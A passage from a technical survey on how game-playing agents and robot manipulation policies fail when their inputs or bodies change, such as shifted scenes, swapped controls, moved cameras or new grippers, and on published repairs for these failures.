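*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* traces one of these failures to its cause. The experimenters built agents called SCoBots, which list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distances, and then choose an action with a human-readable decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the agent's and opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball.

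This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 99%. The paddle may even be the better cue during training, because the ball flickers on the screen.

To test whether pixel agents used the same shortcut, the experimenters made the opponent invisible. The opponent kept playing and the ball moved as before, but both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect an agent's choice, had not revealed the shortcut. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be attending sensibly to everything that moves.

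This drop was avoidable, even though making the opponent invisible removes information. The experimenters deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the SCoBots. The new agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so an agent needs to track only the ball and its own paddle.

The lazy opponent also breaks the correlation, because its paddle stays visible but is useless as a guide to the ball. The scores of five of the six pixel agents in the HackAtari study fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18, on a scale from −21 to 21. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6. It probably relied more on the ball, so agents evidently don't always learn the shortcut.

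### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

An agent that receives a list of objects, or a picture with everything else blacked out, should not be affected by the colour of the background. In the HackAtari study, this held for changes in appearance. A palette change in River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, cut the score of pixel-based PPO from 16,186 to 368. PPO given a picture showing only the objects fell only from 7,948 to 7,638. Its original score was much lower partly because it had trained for a fifth as long.

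Most of the object-based agents, however, failed on most changes to how the game plays. Removing the enemies from Kangaroo or Seaquest cut their performance to zero or nearly zero. The SCoBots had the best record of any agent, losing less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games that people also played.

One reason may be the way these agents receive positions. An object list usually gives each position in screen coordinates, so "a cauldron five pixels to my right" becomes a different pair of numbers at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the right response again for each one. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the player's position from every other position before the agent receives it. If the whole scene moves by some amount c, the new input for an object at p with the player at q is

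(p + c) − (q + c) = p − q,

which is the same as before. The policy can't react to a shift that never reaches it.

They trained agents on 13 games and shifted the picture at test time, without cutting off any of the content. The losses were:

| Agent | Loss when the scene shifts |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% |
| Objects in screen coordinates, transformer | 50% |
| Objects in screen coordinates, plain network | 44% |
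| Objects relative to the player, transformer | about 1% |
| Objects relative to the player, plain network | 5% |

The small losses in the last two rows are only noise between runs, because the inputs are identical by construction. (A transformer is a network that compares every item in its input with every other, and the plain network takes the whole list as one long row of numbers.)

On a selection of HackAtari variations, relative positions reduced the loss from 30% to 4% for the transformer and from 62% to 7% for the plain network. The pixel agent lost only 7%, which is hard to reconcile with the collapses in the earlier study. The two studies used different sets of games and variations, and they also corrected the scores differently, with Derstroff and colleagues subtracting the lowest possible score rather than a random player's. The average loss evidently depends heavily on which variations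 are included.

An agent can play badly even if its inputs stay the same when the scene shifts. In a simple chasing game, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when positions were given relative to itself, but only 1.4 times when they were given relative to a fixed landmark. Neither input changes when the scene shifts, but only positions relative to the agent directly show which way it should go.

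Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, found a similar pattern with a much simpler learner. They sorted objects into five categories, such as "moving and harmful", and trained the learner on a version of Space Invaders. It scored the maximum of 1,000 on the original game and again after they replaced the images or changed the colours and sizes, but only 420 after they rearranged the enemies. DQN fell from 510 to around 300 after each of these changes, close to the 270 scored by random play. The categories protected the learner much better against changes in appearance than against changes in layout.

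### Shuffled sensor readings

An agent that receives a list of objects can come to depend on their order. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list at test time, the plain networks lost 85% to 93% of their scores, with or without relative positions, while the transformers lost nothing. The plain network has a separate set of weights for each place in the list, so when a ball moves from the third place to the first, the network processes it with weights trained on something else. The transformer applies the same weights to every object and then averages the results, so their order has no effect.

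Tang and Ha's cart controller, which kept its score when they shuffled its five readings, uses the same principle on a harder problem. In the Atari lists, every object carries a label that gives its type. The cart's readings are bare numbers, so the controller has to work out which of them is the pole's angle and which is the cart's speed. It does this in four steps:

1. A small network takes one reading and the previous push. Five copies of this network run side by side, with identical weights, one for each reading.
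2. Each copy keeps a memory of its own reading over time. This can reveal what the reading is, because a push changes the cart's speed at once but its position only gradually.
3. From its memory, each copy computes how strongly its reading should count towards each of several totals.
4. A final layer turns these totals into the next push.

Each total has the form m = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅, where oᵢ is a reading and wᵢ its weight. The weight depends on how the reading has behaved, not on its place in the list, so if two readings swap places, their weights move with them and the total stays the same. For example, readings of 3 and 5 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give a total of 4.6 in either order.

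Identifying the sensors protects the agent against shuffling, but it takes time in every episode, even if the sensors are never shuffled.

### Unreliable, restricted and unfamiliar controls

All of these experiments changed the game or what the agent could observe. Far fewer have changed the controls. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most widely used change to the controls, a small one called *sticky actions*. On each frame, there is a fixed probability that the software ignores the agent's new command and repeats the previous one.

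The usual probability is 0.25, so a new command takes effect immediately three times out of four, and the average delay is a third of a frame. This hardly affects an agent that reacts to the screen, but it badly disrupts one that has memorised a sequence of commands. A memorised run with 20 moves that must each happen on an exact frame succeeds with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The original console has no randomness, so without a disturbance like this, a high score might reflect only a memorised sequence.

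Blüml and colleagues used sticky actions at this setting, and the collapses still happened. Training with slightly unreliable controls evidently doesn't prepare an agent for a ball of another colour. The training seems to help only with the kind of disturbance it includes.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a larger change to AlphaStar, the agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that it presented in January 2019. The versions that beat two professional players received information about everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the camera. DeepMind then trained another version that had to choose where to look, and it became almost as strong in the company's internal rankings. A professional beat a prototype of this version that had trained for only seven days. Because this version learned with the camera, its strength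 is an estimate of how well an agent can play at best with the restricted view. It doesn't show how the earlier versions would have played with that view without retraining.

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) studied the zero-shot problem with tools that an agent had never used. In one of their tasks, the agent places objects such as ramps and trampolines to guide a ball to a goal. Their method condenses recordings of each tool's behaviour into a short list of numbers. The policy uses these numbers, rather than the tools' names, to choose among them. The agent can use a new tool at once if it behaves somewhat like a familiar one, but it needs recordings of that tool beforehand.

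The closest published experiment to rewiring a controller uses a maze rather than a commercial game. In *Breaking the Grid* (2026), an agent moves by setting four actuators with five levels each, which gives 5⁴ = 625 possible actions. When the experimenters shuffled the actuators and tested three trained methods without further training, none reached the goal. One had never reached it in the unaltered maze either, so only the other two lost the ability to do so.

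Adding actuators did less damage than shuffling them. With two extra actuators in a regularly structured maze, the paper's new method kept most of its performance, while its main competitor failed. With four extra, all the methods failed. According to the paper, the new method depends on a fixed map of the action space, which can expand slightly as long as each direction keeps its meaning. Shuffling the actuators removes that meaning, even though the agent can still make every movement.

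### Keyboard, mouse and gamepad

Most developers of recent agents that play many games have chosen one control device and used it for every game, so playing more games doesn't necessarily prepare these agents for different controls. *NitroGen*, by Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, uses a gamepad. They collected 40,000 hours of videos from more than 1,000 games in which the player's software displays a small picture of a gamepad with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained one model to read the buttons from this picture, and another to predict them from the rest of the screen. They masked the picture during training so that the second model couldn't copy the answer from it.

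Some players in these videos had changed their button settings, so the same button has different effects in different recordings of one game. Magne and colleagues list this as a source of noise in their data. Such variation might teach an agent how controls differ, as practice with many rotations taught people to expect a rotation. But *NitroGen* receives a single frame and no record of its earlier presses, so it can't infer which settings apply. At best, it can learn the most common ones.

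The pretrained model's skills carry over to new games when it gets some training on them. The researchers left one game out of pretraining, then trained the model on it and compared it with an identical model trained from scratch on the same data. In an action role-playing game, the pretrained model did 52% better at combat, 25% better at navigation and only 5% better at tasks specific to that game. The controller was the same throughout. The researchers expect weaker results on games that people play with a keyboard, which are rare in the training data.

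*Game-TARS* (2025) takes the other approach and reduces every game's controls to mouse movements, mouse clicks and key presses. Its developers argue that such an agent can run on any ordinary computer without modification. This removes the need to rewrite the software for each game, but the same key can still have different effects. The W key moves a character forward in many games and does something else in others, so an agent still has to learn what it does in each game.

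*GameWAM* (2026) describes an agent trained on Minecraft and then moved, without further training, to VoxeLibre, a similar block-based game. The researchers wrote a fixed translation between the new game's controls and the commands the agent had learned. In 20 attempts per task, the agent succeeded 85% of the time at chopping a tree, 80% at placing a block and 10% at killing a cow. The researchers left out tasks that use menus because the two games' menus differ too much. Since the translation handled the change in controls, these figures measure how well the agent coped with a new game, not how well it would have coped with new controls.

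*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) compares *NitroGen*, which uses a gamepad, with Open-P2P, which uses a keyboard and mouse. On five games, *NitroGen* averaged 0.064 and Open-P2P averaged 0.037, while the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.463. The two specialised agents also differ in training data and design, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the gamepad. Both scored so low that swapping their devices could not have lowered their scores much.

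The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the transfer of controls, meaning whether commands keep their intended effect and timing, as a separate question. It also describes an equivalent change for agents that play through text, in which experimenters consistently renamed every term in a benchmark built on the card game Slay the Spire. The results indicate that the models' performance depended partly on what they already knew about the game under its usual names.

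No published study appears to have taken a trained, general game-playing agent and swapped its gamepad for a keyboard, or exchanged its keys, with everything else held fixed. The test would be easy to run on the Atari agents, and unusually, the score to compare against is known in advance. These networks have a separate output for each command, and before training the outputs don't differ systematically. An agent trained from the start with up and down exchanged should therefore reach the same score, on average, as one trained with the normal controls. If an agent trained with the normal controls scored lower after the exchange, the whole loss would be due to its learned policy, because the altered game is no harder to learn.

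A policy with fixed weights will probably do badly when its controls are swapped. In Pong with up and down swapped, an agent that tries to move its paddle towards the ball moves it away, and each further correction makes the error larger, as with the cursor rotated by 180°. One extra line of code that swaps the two commands back would restore the old score.

An agent could also find that line for itself. Jaiswal and Srivastava don't tell their learner what the keys do. It presses them at random and records which way its character moves after each press. If a new object repeatedly appears beside the character after a key is pressed, the learner treats that key as the fire key. They don't report a test with swapped keys, but a learner that repeats this procedure at the start of every game and whenever the controls change would not carry over an old mapping.

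## Robot arms whose camera or starting position is moved

A robot's camera can move relative to its arm, for example when someone bumps the stand or remounts the camera. The same table then appears from a slightly different angle. A policy that used to succeed in nine attempts out of ten may now fail in most of them, even if the camera still shows everything it needs.

### From an image to a movement

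A typical vision-language-action (VLA) model has three parts. A visual encoder divides each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its *features*. A language model combines these features with the words of the instruction. A smaller network, the action head, produces the next few movements, each described by seven numbers: three for the displacement of the end-effector, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Many models also receive the *proprioceptive state*, which is the arm's joint angles or end-effector position, obtained from its own sensors.

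Engineers usually express movements in the robot's *base frame*, a set of axes fixed to its mount, but an image shows the scene along the camera's axes. A point p_cam in the camera's axes lies in the base frame at

p_base = R·p_cam + τ,

where the matrix R describes the camera's orientation and the vector τ its position. A displacement is the difference between two points, so τ cancels:

Δp_base = R·Δp_cam.

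The policy needs the camera's orientation to turn a distance in the image into a movement of the arm, but doesn't receive it as an input. If the camera doesn't move during training, its orientation is the same in every demonstration, and the network can fit all of them by treating it as a constant. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, argue that the network's weights therefore implicitly encode the camera's orientation, and become wrong as soon as the camera turns.

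For example, suppose a camera looks straight down at a table and a cup stands 40 cm directly ahead of the gripper. If the camera is turned 15° about its line of sight, the cup appears 15° to one side in the image. A policy that still relies on the old camera-to-robot rotation R outputs a movement of 38.6 cm forward and 10.4 cm sideways, and the gripper stops about 10 cm from the cup.

A policy that keeps looking and correcting should recover from this error in direction. For the rotated cursor with k = 0.5, a 15° rotation leaves 53% of the remaining distance after each step instead of 50%. VLAs correct less often than the cursor did, because they carry out several movements for each new image (20, or two seconds of motion, in the real-robot tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues). Even so, the wrong direction is probably not the only reason they fail.

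### Seven changes to the same tasks

Fei and colleagues released the LIBERO-Plus benchmark in October 2025. It alters LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, in seven ways. They tested ten models, including OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0. For each change, the table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models and the success rates of two of them.

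| Change | Average loss, ten models | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% before) | π0 (94.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position, angle or distance | 62 points | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 points | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 points | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.5% | 61.0% |
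| Background textures | 23 points | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Fei and colleagues summarise these results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes of camera or starting pose. That describes π0 well, but OpenVLA-OFT stayed above 30% in both cases. The camera changes were also not all modest. Some turned the camera by just 2° to 10°, but others moved it up to 75° around the scene or to twice its original distance.

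Large camera shifts could also push the target out of view, which would degrade the policy's input. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, checked for this in a similar benchmark by replaying human demonstrations under every altered camera. In about 5% of the camera episodes, a goal object never came into view. But OpenVLA-OFT's success still fell to 23% in one severe setting where the goal objects came into view in every episode, so most of the loss comes from the policies rather than from hidden objects. Their middle setting, which moved the camera about 20° around the workspace and changed its distance by a factor of 1.2, cut average success from 93.2% to 44.8%.

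Fei and colleagues found that rewording instructions caused only a small loss because the models largely ignored them. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of ten tasks barely changed, and it fell sharply only on the longest tasks. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. In training, the arrangement of objects usually revealed which task to do, so the models had learned to rely on it instead of the instruction. π0 was a partial exception, losing 33 points when only the wording changed.

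### The 15° result

Li, Jiang and colleagues report a larger drop in success after a smaller shift. They trained π0 on tasks from RLBench, another simulated benchmark, using a single camera viewpoint. π0 succeeded 65.3% of the time from that viewpoint and 6.3% after the camera rotated by 15°, even though the whole scene was still in view.

This test was severe because the model had trained with only one view and the experimenters left out the wrist camera, which would have given it an unchanged image to rely on. The missing wrist camera probably matters a great deal. *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested π0's successor, π0.5, on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus and measured 66.2% success with both cameras. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) masked the wrist camera and measured 16.8%.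 The two teams trained their models separately, so the 49-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the wrist camera contributes.

Rotating a robot's commands without moving its cameras helps separate two possible causes of failure, a wrong R and an unfamiliar image. Cui and colleagues secretly rotated every command in this way. At 10°, three of eight models still succeeded at least 80% of the time, but at 25° the average success rate fell to 27.9%. One model, X-VLA, was barely affected, averaging 96.8% over all five angles against 97.6% without rotation. It outputs target positions instead of displacements, so it can keep reducing the remaining distance to the target. When the camera moved, however, X-VLA averaged only 29.5%. A policy can therefore tolerate rotated commands and still fail when the image changes.

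### Three repairs for a moved camera

The most direct fix is to convert the new image back into the old one. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) freezes the policy and places a separate network in front of it. The network uses the current images and the old and new camera positions to draw the scene as the old camera would have shown it, about 30 times a second. With π0.5, average success over a range of simulated camera shifts rose from 69.9% to 94.5%, and success on the largest shifts rose from 45.0% to 92.5%. Because the policy's weights never changed, it must have kept nearly all of its skill when the camera moved.

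The method requires knowing where both cameras are and converting the images well. Before the team adapted the image network to simulated scenes, the method cut success on the longest tasks from 49.0% to 33.2%. After the adaptation, success on those tasks was 88.6%. The method also works for the wrist camera, where a shift of only 3 cm can halve a policy's success.

Heo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations from many viewpoints, and the model reached 87.2%. On the longest tasks, this training gradually lowered success from the original viewpoint. When the new data covered only one of the ten tasks, the model became worse at the other nine from new viewpoints.

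A second repair changes the axes in which the policy describes its movements. CamVLA, built by Li, Jiang and colleagues, predicts each displacement along the camera's axes, so a movement to the left in the image has the same description wherever the camera is. Another part of the network estimates R, the rotation from the camera's axes to the base's, from the image, and the software multiplies the two to obtain a command in the base frame. After training on 13 viewpoints spaced 15° apart, π0 succeeded 33.2% of the time from viewpoints in between, and CamVLA succeeded 51.4% of the time. Supplying the true R raised CamVLA's success rate only to 52.3%, so errors in the estimate had little effect.

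Even with the true R, CamVLA scored only 26.3% when the training viewpoints were 45° apart. The researchers attribute this decline mainly to changes in the visual features.

Liu, Zhai and colleagues use the camera's axes only for an extra training task. Their model still learns to output commands in the base frame, but it also learns to predict the same movement along each camera's axes. This raised π0.5's score on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes from 66.2% to 75.4%. The camera-specific parts of the model require information about where each camera is, but the team could remove them after training. Removing them raised the score to 78.4%, perhaps because those parts are themselves sensitive to the viewpoint.

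The third repair trains the policy to choose the same action from different views of the same moment. Huang and colleagues reset a simulator to stored states and rendered each state from two cameras to make 338,575 pairs of images. Their training penalises differences between the movements the model predicts for the two images in each pair. With the wrist camera masked, π0.5 scored 16.8% after training on the fixed camera, 79.8% after training on the paired images without the penalty, and 87.2% with it.

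Most of that gain came from the varied images, whose camera positions covered the same range as the test. The penalty helped only when it compared predictions for the same moment. When the experimenters paired different moments, success fell to 25.8%. In a further test with some camera positions left out of training, the penalty still helped with new directions around the table and new distances, but it lowered success at a new height.

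### Recalibrating the visual features with one demonstration

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, examine which part of the policy a moved camera disrupts. They divide a VLA into *spatial modelling*, the visual encoder that represents where things are, and *physical modelling*, the language model and action head that produce the actions. A moved camera changes neither the task nor how the arm responds, so they suspected that physical modelling still worked but was receiving features outside the range it was trained on.

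To test this, they froze all of π0.5 and inserted one small correction between its two parts. Each patch of the image has 2,048 features, which together form a list F. The correction multiplies and shifts each feature:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β,

where γ and β are lists of 2,048 numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The same γ and β apply to every patch of every image, so the whole correction contains 4,096 numbers, in a model with about 3.3 billion. The team learned them from one demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint. Average success on LIBERO from new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%.

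The second version adjusts the encoder itself by adding a correction BA to each of its weight matrices W, where B and A are thin matrices. For a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, thin matrices of width 16 contain 32,000 numbers in total instead of a million. This version trained 4.7 million numbers and reached 90.8%. Applying the same kind of correction throughout the model required training 467 million numbers and reached 90.3%, so allowing the language model and action head to change brought no further benefit.

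Where the correction is applied matters as well as its size. On a broader test that also varied lighting, textures and image noise, π0.5 scored 83.6% without adaptation and 90.5% with the 4,096-number correction. With about 131,000 trainable numbers added instead as extra inputs alongside the image and text, it scored 75.1%.

These results are strong evidence that the policy lost interface competence but kept most of its task competence when the camera changed. Once its inputs had been adjusted, it could still choose an object, approach it and grasp it.

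They are weaker evidence that the fault lies in the visual features. A correction in one place can compensate for a fault in another, just as rotating either the image or the commands can repair a rotated cursor. For example, the constant β might signal to the later layers which camera is in use. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't settle where the fault lies, because it assumes that a simple correction can bring the features close to the originals. It proves only that if the features are close, the policy's actions will be too.

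Each task had its own demonstration, so the experiment also doesn't show that the same correction for the new camera would work across tasks. A better test would be to learn γ and β from one task and use them on the others.

### A different starting pose

Moving the arm before a task begins makes the policy start from an unfamiliar state and perform a movement that no demonstration contains. The cameras and motors work as before, so this isn't strictly a change of interface. LIBERO-Plus shifts the initial joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, or roughly 6° to 29° if the values are in radians, as is usual in such simulators.

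Making a policy robust to moved cameras doesn't necessarily make it robust to new starting poses. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that handles new starting poses better than moved cameras, with success rates of 96.2% and 60.9%.

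One possible cause of failure is the proprioceptive state, which includes the arm's reported position. If every demonstration begins from the same pose, this position predicts the next movement, and a policy can replay the familiar path while making little use of the camera images. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports an example with a real robot that puts a pen into a holder. Policies that received the state failed completely at new table heights. They did much better when the experimenters shifted the reported height to match the table, or added random errors of up to 5 cm to it during training.

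However, the models in Cui and colleagues' simulated tests hardly used the arm's reported state. Random errors in the reported position left average success unchanged, and OpenVLA-OFT scored the same 97.0% on one group of tasks even when its reported pose was completely wrong. These models seem to get the arm's position from the images instead. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) points out that a shortcut based on the starting pose can also work through the images, since the arm is visible in them. That paper is about two-armed robots, whose starting pose can bias which hand they use.

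The simplest repair is to move the arm to a familiar pose before the policy takes over. *Retrieve to Act* (2026) trains a separate model on the starting poses in the demonstrations, which outputs a familiar pose when the robot begins somewhere unfamiliar. The camera-frame training by Liu, Zhai and colleagues works without this step, and it helped more with new starting poses than with moved cameras. It raised the success rate for new poses from 67.2% to 88.4%, or to 81.2% without the camera-specific parts.

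### Current figures in simulation and on real robots

*E0.5* (2026) reports some of the highest zero-shot scores on LIBERO-Plus, with 88.8% over all seven changes, 84.4% for moved cameras and 83.7% for new starting poses. Training on altered cameras raises the camera score, from 58.1% to 95.4% in *ZimaBlue* (2026). Models have improved greatly since October 2025, when the best of the ten models scored 66.4% with moved cameras and 50.3% from new starting poses.

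Some recent models are less robust. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 succeeds 63%, 46% and 29% of the time at three increasing levels of camera shift. Average scores can also obscure severe failures. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested two models from many starting poses, and their average robustness score ranged from 13.6 to 89.0 depending on the setting. Fei and colleagues also found that two simultaneous changes reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than their separate effects would predict. Outside the laboratory, several changes will often occur together.

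Evidence from real robots is thinner, and most of the scores are lower:

| Repair | Needed for the new camera | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the image (Heo and colleagues) | Camera positions | 69.9% → 94.5% | About as good as from the old view; 10 attempts on each of 4 tasks |
| Predict along the camera's axes (Li, Jiang and colleagues) | Nothing | 33.2% → 51.4% | 16.0% → 29.3% at 15° |
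| Camera axes as extra training, camera-specific parts removed (Liu, Zhai and colleagues) | Nothing | 66.2% → 78.4% | 28.3% → 58.3%, moved cameras and starting poses combined |
| Same action across views (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing | 79.8% → 87.2% | 53.3% → 74.4% |
| Recalibrate the features (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | One demonstration per task | 48.5% → 90.8% | Consistent success on 5 tasks, without published rates |

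The final scores can't be used to rank the repairs, because each team chose its own tasks and camera shifts. The starting scores for π0.5 alone range from 48.5% to 79.8%, and the model that scored 79.8% had already been trained on varied views.

The real-robot tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues are the most detailed, with 60 attempts per task at each angle. Ordinary π0, trained from five viewpoints, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts with the cameras in place, 53.3% after a 5° rotation, 39.3% after 10° and 16.0% after 15°. CamVLA, the repaired policy, started at 79.0% and fell to 29.3% at 15°. Both policies lost most of their success after a rotation that a person might not notice, though CamVLA kept 37% of its original success rate and π0 kept 25%.

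## Robot arms given a different gripper, arm or hand

Moving a camera changes only what a policy sees, but a new gripper also changes where the robot's fingertips end up when its motors turn. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) call these two problems the visual gap and the kinematic gap. To test the visual gap separately, they put a five-fingered hand on an arm whose policies had trained with a two-jaw gripper, and converted every movement to suit the hand. Two policies that could see the unfamiliar hand through the wrist camera fell from about 88% task progress to 54% and 60%. A third, trained with the gripper masked out of the images, still reached 82%.

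### Converting the motion

Two calculations can correct for most of the kinematic difference between two robots. *Forward kinematics* takes the angles of a robot's joints and gives the positions of its fingertips. *Inverse kinematics* takes the wanted fingertip positions and gives the joint angles that would produce them. It can have one answer, many or none. To convert a command, software applies forward kinematics to the old robot, then inverse kinematics to the new one.

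Suppose an arm has two links of 40 cm each, a shoulder 40 cm above the table, and a wrist that keeps the gripper pointing straight down. The old gripper is 13 cm long. The policy outputs joint angles that put the wrist 40 cm out from the shoulder and 15 cm above the table, with the jaws 6 cm apart.

1. By forward kinematics, the two jaw tips are 15 − 13 = 2 cm above the table, at 37 cm and 43 cm from the shoulder.
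2. The new hand's thumb has to go where one jaw tip would have been, and its middle finger where the other would have been.
3. The hand is 18 cm long, and the midpoint of those two fingertips lies 2 cm farther out than the wrist. So the wrist belongs 38 cm out and 2 + 18 = 20 cm above the table.
4. The squared distance from shoulder to wrist is then 38² + 20² = 1,844. By the law of cosines, the elbow angle φ satisfies cos φ = (40² + 40² − 1,844)/(2·40·40) = 0.424, which gives φ ≈ 65°. The shoulder angle follows in the same way.

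With the old gripper, the elbow angle was 72°. If the software had passed the old angles to the arm unchanged, the arm would have moved the new fingertips toward a point 3 cm below the table top.

The conversion also has to run in reverse, because many policies read the robot's joint angles. After each movement, the software calculates where the new fingertips are and gives the policy the angles the old robot would have with its jaws in the same place. In the example, the elbow sensor reads 65° and the policy receives 72°.

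Piseno and colleagues simplify this method by using the calculation only to place the arm. The policy's single open-or-close number moves the fingers between a preset open shape and a preset closed one. Their arm has seven joints, so many sets of joint angles put the fingertips in the same place. The software favors those that keep the wrist near its starting orientation, which makes the motion stable but suppresses tilting that would help with some tasks.

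In *Mirage*, Chen, Hari and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance drops after a robot swap when the new robot moves correctly. They trained policies that received the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers instead of images, so the new robot's appearance could not affect them. The policies learned on a Franka arm in simulation and then controlled other arms with no further training.

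| Task | Franka | Five other arms with the Franka gripper | Four other arms with their own two-jaw grippers | Jaco arm with its three-jaw gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100% | 99–100% | 84–100% | 95% |
| Stack blocks | 95% | 94–96% | 81–87% | 66% |
| Move a can | 98% | 96–98% | 83–90% | 55% |
| Assemble two pieces | 96% | 88–92% | 70–92% | 34% |
| Square peg | 81% | 21–83% | 48–75% | 1% |

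Changing the arm reduced performance only slightly, except on the peg task, which leaves the least room for error. A new two-jaw gripper usually reduced it somewhat more. A three-jaw gripper reduced it the most, because it has to grip an object differently, and placing the fingers correctly doesn't help when the grasp is wrong for the hand.

These results also depended on a controller that waits for the new arm to reach each commanded position. When Chen and colleagues sent the commands without waiting, performance dropped significantly, because arms differ in how they respond to the same command.

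### Hiding the gripper from the policy

Even if the arm moves correctly, a different gripper still changes the camera image. Piseno and colleagues trained a policy on DROID, a collection of about 75,000 recordings in which people steer a Franka arm with one model of dark two-jaw gripper. The gripper fills a large part of every wrist-camera frame, always in roughly the same place, so the policy was never trained on a wrist-camera frame without it.

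Their method, Cloak, works out from the gripper's known shape and joint readings which pixels it covers. In the policy's visual encoder, each of an image's 256 patches gathers information from the others by *attention*. Patch j contributes with weight

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where sⱼ is a learned score of its relevance. Cloak sets sⱼ to −∞ for every patch that the gripper more than half covers. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those patches contribute nothing, and the remaining weights still add up to 1.

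However, a policy could still learn the old gripper's outline from the mask, just as it had learned the gripper's colour. During training, the software therefore distorts the mask at random by adding rounded bars to its edge and cutting discs out of it. It also fills the gripper's pixels with another part of the same image so that the gripper doesn't show through the cuts. At test time, it just masks whatever hand is on the arm.

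The team tested each policy on four tasks: putting an object in a container, taking one out, moving one next to another, and folding or unfolding a towel. Each task had 12 arrangements of objects and instructions, which gives 48 trials for each policy on each body. *Progress* is the share of a task's stages that the robot completed, and success means completing the last stage. The table gives average progress, with the success rate in brackets.

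| Body | π0.5, gripper visible | LAP-VLA, gripper visible | Cloak, gripper masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper | 89% (77%) | 88% (75%) | 88% (75%) |
| Different two-jaw gripper, same arm | 69% (38%) | 61% (31%) | 85% (69%) |
| Different arm and gripper | 70% (44%) | 69% (29%) | 86% (71%) |
| Five-fingered hand, same arm | 54% (17%) | 60% (31%) | 82% (63%) |

The comparison with π0.5 isolates the effect of the mask better than the other comparison does. Both policies start from the same model, follow the same training recipe on DROID and convert motions in the same way, so the mask is the main difference between them. With the hand, the gap in progress is 27 points, about four and a half times its standard error.

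LAP-VLA commands wrist positions instead of joint angles, so the team did not use the same conversion. They corrected for the size of each new gripper and wrote the missing control software themselves. Some of its loss in performance could come from that software.

Progress scores understate the losses. A policy that always reached the right object and then did nothing would score 29%, because reaching is the first of three or four stages. π0.5 retained only 22% of its success rate on the five-fingered hand, while Cloak retained 83%. In the recorded examples, π0.5 typically approached the object and then grasped inaccurately.

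Removing the wrist camera is a simpler way to hide the gripper. A version of π0.5 trained with only the external camera made 37% progress with the original gripper and 38% with the hand. This fits the view that the wrist image causes most of the loss, but the policy did so poorly with the original gripper that it had little room to get worse. The LIBERO-Plus tests suggested that a wrist camera helps a policy cope with a moved external camera, but having one also makes the policy vulnerable to a new hand.

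On the five-fingered hand, randomly distorting the mask during training helped at least as much as the mask itself. Progress with an undistorted mask was 65%, about 11 points above the unmasked policy and 17 below the full method. Distortion made no clear difference on the other two-jaw gripper (83% against 85%), presumably because its outline is closer to the original's.

The test with the five-fingered hand was also easier than it sounds. Piseno and colleagues built a camera mount that put the fingers at about the same place in the image as the old jaws, and they used the hand as a two-fingered pincer. They make no claim about skills that need more fingers. They also didn't train a policy on the hand from the start, so nobody knows how much of the remaining loss was avoidable.

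### Painting the old robot back in

Mirage leaves the trained policy unchanged and edits its camera images during the task. The software erases the new robot, fills in the background, and draws the old robot with its gripper in the same position. In simulation, a policy that stacked blocks 97% of the time on the Franka succeeded 17% of the time on another arm with the same gripper, even with the motion converted for the new arm. Editing the images raised success to 84%. When the gripper changed too, editing raised success from 5% to 80%.

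Chen and colleagues tested the two repairs separately and together on real robots. Their motion repair was a change of coordinates, needed partly because the two grippers are mounted on the Franka at a 45° angle to each other.

| Task and swap | Before the swap | No repair | Motion only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
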